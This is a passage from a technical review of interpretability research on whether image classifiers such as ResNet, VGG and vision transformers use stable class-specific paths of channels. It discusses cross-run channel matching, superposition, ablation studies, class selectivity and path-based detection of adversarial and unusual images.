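The rotated scores measure how much agreement matching can find between channels and arbitrary mixtures of channels. The original channels scored higher in every layer, so at least some individual channels recur across training runs. The margin varies greatly, from 3% in one ResNet-50 layer to 181% in another.

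Agreement between networks was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. For stable class paths we would want the opposite, because classes differ most in the upper layers. The scores may be slightly too low, because a feature that two networks detect at slightly different positions would count as a mismatch.

Channels can also recur across networks for reasons unrelated to the classes. When Kapoor and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without labels, rotation still reduced the average agreement by about 15%. They also tracked agreement during training with a looser measure that allows rotations. Nearly all of it appeared within the first pass through the data, well before accuracy peaked. They conclude that most of the agreement comes from shared images and architecture rather than from the final solution to the task.

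The two best studies disagree about untrained networks. Kapoor and colleagues found less agreement between untrained networks than between trained ones, especially in deep layers. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found the reverse for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where two random networks matched better than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. The correlation between matched channels stayed almost constant as they made the network up to 32 times wider.

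Brown and colleagues average over all layers, which may explain part of the conflict. Kapoor and colleagues report that early layers change little in training and sometimes become less alike, so an average that includes them could hide an increase in later layers. The studies also use different images and architectures. Until someone varies these factors separately, a matched correlation of, say, 0.4 is hard to interpret without the same layer's value in untrained networks.

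All these scores are averages over every channel in a layer, but differences between class paths depend on the channels that favour some classes over others. One could select the channels that most strongly prefer one class and check whether their matched partners in the other network prefer it too. With ten classes, unrelated partners would prefer the same class about one time in ten. For cats, this test would show whether the two networks have similar numbers of channels that favour the class and whether matching pairs them, though it would still not distinguish ear detectors from fur detectors.

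The matching approach may not work at all for vision transformers. Kapoor and colleagues compared the vector that the transformer uses to compute its final answer, and found that rotating it made no detectable difference to the matching score. The vector's individual dimensions therefore don't seem to recur across training runs, even where the vectors as a whole have similar geometry.

### When should the same channels recur?

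*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that separately trained networks must have matching channels if a linear map converts one network's sums (the values before the ReLU) into the other's in two neighbouring layers, and if the task makes real use of the channels.

The proof relies on the ReLU's bend at zero. Suppose one network computes ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), and the other computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b). Before the ReLU, a linear map converts either pair into the other. After it, the first network's outputs bend where a = 0 or b = 0, and the second network's outputs bend where a = −b or a = b. A linear map can't move a bend, so the networks can't agree in the next layer if that layer uses these outputs. The networks can agree in both layers only if the bends coincide, which means the channels match except for scale.

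The theorem also guarantees that if the task requires using at least m of a layer's d channels, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's channels have an exact partner. For example, if the task requires at least 128 of 512 channels, a quarter of the layer's channels are guaranteed a partner. The rest may differ from run to run.

Practical networks usually have more channels than they need, which weakens the guarantee, and two networks never agree exactly. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, in which matching channels eventually appear as two networks approach linear agreement. Li and colleagues' large prediction errors suggest that their networks were far from such agreement in the upper layers. The theory therefore supports stable paths mainly for small networks on hard tasks. It also concerns the channels used for the task as a whole, which may or may not be critical for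 a particular class such as cats.

### The same features, divided differently

Two networks can detect the same features but distribute them differently among their channels. This can happen under superposition, when a network represents more features than it has channels. For example, a layer with two channels might represent four features: ears and fur for cats, and wings and engines for airliners.

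| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cat path | Airliner path | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | ears, fur | wings, engines | {1} | {2} | 0 |
| Second network | ears, wings | fur, engines | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 1 |

Both networks recognise cats by ears and fur, but the classes have separate paths in the first network and identical paths in the second. Matching channels between the networks can't remove this difference, because each channel shares exactly one of its two features with each channel of the other network. If the features occur independently and with equal strength, all four correlations are 0.5 and both pairings are equally good. Class-specificity at the level of channels could therefore change from one training run to the next, even if the features and the decisions stayed the same.

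Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, showed the effect in toy networks that compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random weights. For nearly every neuron, the mix of shared features correlated below 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network.

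They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. The autoencoder is a small network that represents the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With 16 and 32 neurons, the features from the two autoencoders matched much better than the neurons did. With 8 neurons, the features matched less well, probably because the two networks had few features in common.

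In two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders' features matched between networks better than the channels did in a deep layer, but worse in a middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest that middle layers hold simpler features that already have their own channels, so the autoencoder only adds errors. They acknowledge that the autoencoders may construct new features instead of recovering the network's own.

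If superposition is common in deep layers, where classes differ most, channel paths will understate how much two networks have in common there. One could also build paths from autoencoder features and compare both kinds of path on the same pair of networks. Higher agreement between feature paths would suggest that the networks compute the same function but divide it among channels differently. Autoencoders also start from random weights, so the experiment should train two on the same network to measure how much they disagree.

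### Comparing tables of class overlap

It is possible to compare two networks without matching any channels:

1. In the first network, calculate the similarity between the class paths of every pair of classes. Ten classes give a table of 45 values.
2. Do the same in the second network, with the same images, extraction method and settings.
3. Correlate the two lists of 45 values.
4. Shuffle the class names in one table many times, and check how often the correlation is as high as for the true names.

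Channel order has no effect on these tables, because each similarity is computed within a single network. If cats overlap with dogs more than with airliners in both networks, the tables match in that respect, even if the overlap involves different channels in each. The shuffling in step 4 is necessary because the 45 values are not independent. Each class appears in nine of them, so one class with an unusually small path can affect a fifth of the table.

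A high correlation would show that the pattern of sharing is stable, but the paths themselves could still differ. One network might recognise cats and dogs by their ears and another by their fur, and both would show a large overlap between the two classes. The correlation also ignores the overall level of overlap, so two networks would correlate perfectly even if every similarity were 0.2 higher in one of them. The average difference is therefore worth reporting as well.

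The images alone could produce the agreement between networks. If handwritten 1s have small paths in every network, for example, those paths will always have low similarity to the paths of other digits. Comparing two untrained networks would show how much of the agreement arises this way.

A low correlation is also hard to interpret. Similarity hardly varies between pairs of classes in Gan and colleagues' AlexNet results, so sampling error could hide the real differences. If the error and the real differences had equal variance, even networks with the same underlying table would have an expected correlation of only 0.5. Building each network's table twice, from separate halves of the images, would show how closely tables from the same network can agree.

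### Same initial weights, different data order

The third comparison avoids the matching problem by starting two networks from the same random weights and training them on the images in different orders. Each channel starts out identical in both networks, so we can compare the paths by channel number. Running the matching procedure as well would show whether channels with the same number are still each other's best match after training.

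This comparison isolates the effect of data order, not the initial weights, which may have a larger effect. The two networks are identical before training, and so are their paths, so some of their later agreement comes from their shared starting weights. We should therefore extract the cat path from the untrained network too. If the two trained cat paths share no more channels with each other than with that starting path, their agreement may be left over from the random initial weights.

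Whether channels keep their roles probably depends on the training settings. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that two networks with a shared start end up linearly connected under some settings but not others. Two networks are linearly connected if every weighted average of their weights also performs well. Connection after a shared start was neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a channel pairing that connects networks with separate starts. Path agreement after a shared start would therefore be a poor guide to agreement between networks with separate starts.

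Linear connectivity is weak evidence that the channels agree. Brown and colleagues found that wider networks are easier to average, even though the correlation between their matched channels hardly changes with width. They attribute much of this to robustness, since a wide network can tolerate the other network's weights as it would noise.

The closest evidence about sets of units comes from pruning. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) repeatedly pruned networks from the same initial weights, with some of the other randomness also fixed, and compared the surviving connections. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, pruning removed 80% of the connections. The overlap expected by chance was about 10%, close to the Jaccard similarity of 0.11 for random sets of this size.

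| Layer | Overlap between surviving connections |
|---|---|
| 1 | very high, in some cases above 70% |
| 2 | 30–60% |
| 3 | around 30% |
| 4 | 30–40% |

If these percentages are Jaccard similarities, an overlap of 30% means that each set shares about 46% of its connections with the other, compared with 20% by chance. Repeated runs therefore tend to keep some of the same connections, most clearly in the first layer, but more than half of the surviving connections in the third layer can differ. The networks' connections also corresponded from the start, an advantage that independently trained networks lack.

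These sets serve all the classes, so they can't show whether cats and dogs have separate paths. Even if every run produced the same set, each class could use a different part of it each time. Class paths are unlikely to recur, though, if the connections that matter for the whole task don't.

Brown and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the variation between runs. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks greatly increased the matched correlation in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. Much of the disagreement in the upper layers may therefore originate in the lower ones. Researchers could use networks with shared lower layers to test whether training assigns the same upper channels to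 cats each time, though the result would apply only to networks that share those layers.

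## Do ablation and anomaly detection confirm class-specific paths?

Overlap scores show which units two paths share, but not whether the network's accuracy depends on them. Researchers test this by switching units off (ablation) and measuring how much accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the units matter for the images tested. Removing a class-specific path should also lower accuracy more on one class than on the others, but most ablation experiments don't measure this difference.

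### Switching off an image's critical channels

Wang and colleagues ablated the paths that Distillation Guided Routing (DGR) had found in VGG-16. For each ImageNet photograph, they switched off only the channels with the highest gates on that photograph's path. An average path contains about 571 of the network's 4,224 channels. Removing the top 1% of the path, about five or six channels, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, from 70.79% to about 37%. Removing the whole path brought accuracy close to zero.

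This is good evidence that DGR finds channels that matter for the image. Wang and colleagues did not remove random channels for comparison, but removing six random channels out of 4,224 is unlikely to do as much damage.

The experiment doesn't show that the path is specific to the image's class. Average accuracy could fall just as far if the same six edge detectors had the highest gate values on every photograph. Ruling this out would require switching off the channels critical for cats and testing whether the network still recognizes an airliner.

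### A table of losses for every class

A full test would remove each class's path in turn and measure the loss of accuracy in every class. The paths should be the same size, and the test images should be different from those used to build the paths. For comparison, the test would also remove random sets of units, with as many units in each layer as the class paths have. The results might look like these invented numbers, given in percentage points of accuracy lost.

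| Removed units | Cat images | Dog images | Airliner images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat path | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| Dog path | 38 | 55 | 10 |
| Airliner path | 9 | 11 | 50 |
| Random units, matched by layer | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Removing the cat path lowers accuracy by 60 points on cats but only 35 on dogs, but this alone could mean that cats are easier to misclassify whenever any filters are removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such differences between classes when it removed 10% or 25% of the filters in single layers of VGG-19 and averaged the damage over many ablations. In some layers, the damage to a particular class was much larger or smaller than the average.

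We should therefore also compare the numbers within a column. Cats lose 60 points without the cat path and 38 without the dog path, a difference of 22. Dogs lose 55 points without the dog path and 35 without the cat path, a difference of 20. The sum, 42, measures specificity for this pair. It isn't inflated if one class is more fragile or one path matters more to the whole network. If both paths consisted of the same edge detectors, all four losses could be large, but the sum would be near zero.

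Accuracy within a class can also mislead. If the damaged network labeled every picture "dog", its accuracy on dogs would be 100%, even though it could no longer tell a dog from anything else. The table therefore also needs a count of how often the network gives each label to images of other classes.

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the removed unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing a unit at its average value did more damage than fixing it at zero. Researchers should use the same replacement value for the class paths and the random sets.

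Nobody seems to have published such a table for class paths extracted from an image classifier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) came closest in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They measured the loss of accuracy in each class but chose the units differently. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs from 365 types of scene. Its last convolutional layer has a channel that responds to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Switching off a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

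For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some loss, even if the channel has nothing to do with that class. But chance fluctuations should also produce equally large gains in other classes, and Zhou and colleagues found only slight ones. The worst-hit classes also matched what the channels respond to.

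They then removed several channels together, repeatedly switching off the channel in the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced a given class's accuracy. Removing five channels lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of channels from the same layer made almost no difference.

However, this procedure selects channels for the damage they do to one class when removed, so large damage to that class is partly guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues don't report how removing the ten channels affected the other 364 classes. A path method might also not select the same ten, because it looks for channels that contribute to an answer. If two channels both detect beds, both contribute, but removing either one alone may do little harm.

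### Do class-selective units matter?

Zhou and colleagues were responding to Morcos and colleagues, who had argued that units with a strong preference for one class are not especially important. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with a selectivity index:

(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and b is its mean activation on all the others. A channel that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.8. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

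They then switched off one unit at a time and measured the effect on the network's error over all classes. In a small network for MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its effect on error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing others.

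Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the loss in overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the loss in the worst-affected class well. These results are compatible because averaging over many classes obscures a large loss in one. With 365 classes, removing a channel that matters to only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites a similar finding that neurons with general features strongly affect overall accuracy, while those with class-specific features have a smaller but still noticeable effect.

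Averaging over classes obscures single-class losses less in CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes completely would lower overall accuracy by ten points. Even there, if ablating a selective channel lowers accuracy on its class by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by 2 points, which is less than if ablating a general channel lowers accuracy on every class by 3 points. The negative correlation is therefore compatible with class-specific channels, although Morcos and colleagues' measurements can't confirm that they exist.

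Another weakness of removing one unit at a time is that other units may hold the same information and take over. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 study in which removing single units gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but removing several together showed selectivity to be mildly beneficial. This matters for paths because they consist of many units.

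Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation can show only what a trained network relies on, not whether it had to learn selective units. They trained networks with an added term in the objective that raises or lowers selectivity, and concluded that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can impair them. In follow-up work, promoting selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while reducing it made them more robust to natural disturbances.

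The most recent contribution to this debate, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, concludes that the effect depends on timing and that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs. Leavitt and Morcos had hardly examined timing, apart from one set of controls that phased in the extra term over the first five epochs.

These results don't settle whether paths are class-specific. If a network works well after being trained against selectivity, then a classifier can do without highly selective channels, but an ordinary network may still use them. Paths can also differ between classes when no single channel is selective. Suppose a network uses channels 1 and 2 to recognize cats, 2 and 3 to recognize dogs, and 1 and 3 to recognize horses. Each channel serves two classes, but no two classes have the same path, and removing channels 1 and 2 would reduce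 accuracy most for cats.

How class-specific the paths are may also depend on the kind of network. Morcos and colleagues found that channels were much less class-selective in networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values during training. But individual channels in these networks contained more information about class, presumably because each responded to several classes in different degrees. A path used almost exclusively by one class in a network without batch normalization might therefore have no equivalent in a network that uses it.

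### Networks cut down to a single class

Another way to test a path is to keep it and remove the rest. Yu and colleagues did this with their VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. For each class, they kept only 52 of the 512 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers, then tested whether the remaining network could, without retraining, tell that class from the others (for example, cat or not cat). They also set the constant terms in the output layer to zero, because these no longer suited the smaller network. Removing the filters reduced the model from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes.

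These one-class networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class on average, and never less than 95%. They also wrongly accepted 11.0% of the images from other classes, which are nine times as numerous. With 1,000 test images per class, an average network accepts about 986 images of its own class and 990 of other classes, so only about half of the images it accepts belong to its class.

A tenth of the upper filters is thus enough to recognise a class, if we tolerate many false alarms. But other classes may not need different filters. The 52 filters kept for cats might recognise dogs just as well if one read the "dog" output instead. Yu and colleagues report no test of this, and they didn't try 52 random filters per layer.

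The cat and dog networks have the fewest false alarms, at 9.6% and 9.1%, while the other eight range from 10.8% to 12.6%. If false alarms came mainly from filters shared by similar classes, we would expect these two to have the most. The cat network may have few because it is stricter, since it also misses the most images of its own class, but the dog network misses only 2%. This weakly suggests that the false alarms come mostly from the crude cut and not from overlap between related classes.

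Wang and colleagues (2019) derived each sub-network by training on the contrast between one class and all the others, so some difference between the sub-networks is built in. They grouped the gate values of the 1,000 sub-networks, one for each ImageNet class, into 25 clusters. One cluster includes French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog, and another includes several kinds of hound. But airliner, lighthouse and boathouse are also grouped together, although they have little in common apart from the sky and open space around them, so the gates may partly reflect typical backgrounds.

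They also tested the sub-networks in two applications. The first used saliency maps to locate the object in a photograph, with the sub-network for the requested class replacing the full network. The localization error fell in 16 of 18 combinations of network and mapping method, typically by one to four points in AlexNet and VGG-16. The second detected adversarial images by measuring how far an image's features lie from those typical of the nearest class. When the detector had been trained on the same kind of attack, using features from the class's own sub-network improved the detection score in nine of twelve cases, with changes ranging from −1.5 to +2.8 points on a 100-point scale.

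The gains suggest that the sub-networks preserve what matters for their class. But Wang and colleagues did not try the sub-network of a different class, so the cleaner saliency maps may come from removing channels in general. If an object finder worked as well on pictures of fireboats with the schooner's sub-network as with the fireboat's own, that would show that the choice of class hardly matters. The same question remains open for the broader approach in *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2020), which explains networks through groups of important channels.

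### Detecting images that don't fit

Several groups offer their path-based detectors as evidence for class paths. Zhao and colleagues tested such detectors on the widest range of unusual inputs: adversarial images, ordinary images from other datasets, random noise, and fooling images, which are meaningless patterns evolved until a network assigns them to a class with high confidence.

Their own detector uses lines with one neuron per layer. In a convolutional layer, the "neuron" is a whole channel, represented by its average value. Each line is the result of 5,000 attempted random mutations. For each line, the detector records the activation values of a class's normal training images and fits a boundary around them. A new image is suspicious if its values fall outside the boundary of its predicted class. The detector decides by a vote across 21 lines per class.

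Zhao and colleagues compared this with two uses of the effective path. In the first, they measured how similar an image's path is to the class path, as Qiu and colleagues had done. In the second, they took 21 random lines from the same class path and applied their own boundary method to the activation values. The table shows the range of scores over five networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Guessing would score 0.5.

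| Unusual images | Effective path, similarity | Effective path, activation values | Zhao and colleagues' lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images, five attacks | 0.73–0.99 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Images from other datasets | 0.78–0.98 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.70–0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fooling images | 0.42–0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Path similarity misses many images from other datasets, but even its lowest score is well above guessing, so Zhao and colleagues are a little harsh in calling it ineffective. With the threshold set to let 95% of normal images pass, it caught between 26% and 88% of the images from other datasets. It failed on fooling images, scoring below 0.5 in four of the five networks, which means that these meaningless patterns fitted the class path slightly better than real photographs did.

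They explain that the effective path depends on the predicted probability, so a fooling image and a real one have similar paths when the network is equally confident about both. A close match to the cat path therefore shows that the network predicted "cat" in a typical way, but the image may contain nothing like a cat.

The near-perfect scores in the middle column come from units on the same class paths, so the activation values must contain information that is lost when we record only which units are on the path. This is less clear for adversarial images, where similarity scored higher than activation values in 11 of 25 combinations of network and attack. The detection method also changes along with the type of data, so the higher scores may not be due entirely to the activation values.

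High scores for the selected lines aren't evidence that those lines are critical for a class. Zhao and colleagues chose the lines because they separated normal images from examples of anomalies, and the main adversarial version used the same five types of attack for selection and testing. For random noise, the selected lines were hardly better than the best of the random starting lines in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. Noise evidently disturbs so many channels that almost any selection of them is enough to detect it.

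### A detector can work when classes share a path

Suppose cats and dogs have the same class path of 100 units, and every normal image of either animal uses 30 of them. An attacker alters a cat picture until the network classifies it as a dog, and the alteration also activates three units that normal images never use. The altered image has 30 of its 33 units on the dog path, a containment of 0.91, while normal images have a containment of 1. The detector can catch every attack of this kind even though the two classes have identical paths.

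Detection therefore tests whether an image is unusual for the network, which need not depend on its class. The detector that Wang and colleagues built seems to work this way. It uses an image's DGR gates to classify the image as normal or adversarial. The best version scored 0.905 when trained on one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, plus an adversarial copy of each photograph, and 0.915 with ten photographs per class. One example is hardly enough to learn the typical path of a class, so the detector probably learned signs of an attack that are common to many classes. Qiu and colleagues also found that their detector recognised types of attack it had not been trained on, which suggests that different attacks disturb paths in similar ways.

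If detectors depended on differences between classes, attacks should be harder to detect when the original and target classes have similar paths. Gan and colleagues checked this with attacks designed to evade their detector. They altered an image until its activations resembled those of a normal image from the target class. Detection accuracy did not correlate strongly with the similarity between the two class paths. They see this as an advantage because an attacker gains little by choosing a target class with a similar path.

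The result suggests that the detector relies on something other than the difference between the two classes, which would count against class-specificity, but the evidence is weak either way. The similarities reach only 0.34, so the test includes no pair of classes that share most of their units. Each point on the graph is also an average over all attacks up to a given similarity, which makes any decline at the upper end look smaller. If accuracy were 0.95 for most attacks but 0.65 for the tenth of attacks with the most similar classes, the curve would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92.

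A successful detector shows that paths contain information about the input and that attacks change them. One could test whether it also depends on class-specific paths by giving it the wrong path. For an image classified as a cat, the detector would measure similarity to the path of a randomly chosen other class, leaving out the last layer, and one would retrain its final classifier on these scores. If accuracy is 0.94 with the cat path and 0.93 with the wrong path, nearly all of the detector's success comes from properties that the classes share. If accuracy falls to 0.6 with the wrong path, the detector depends on properties specific to the cat path.
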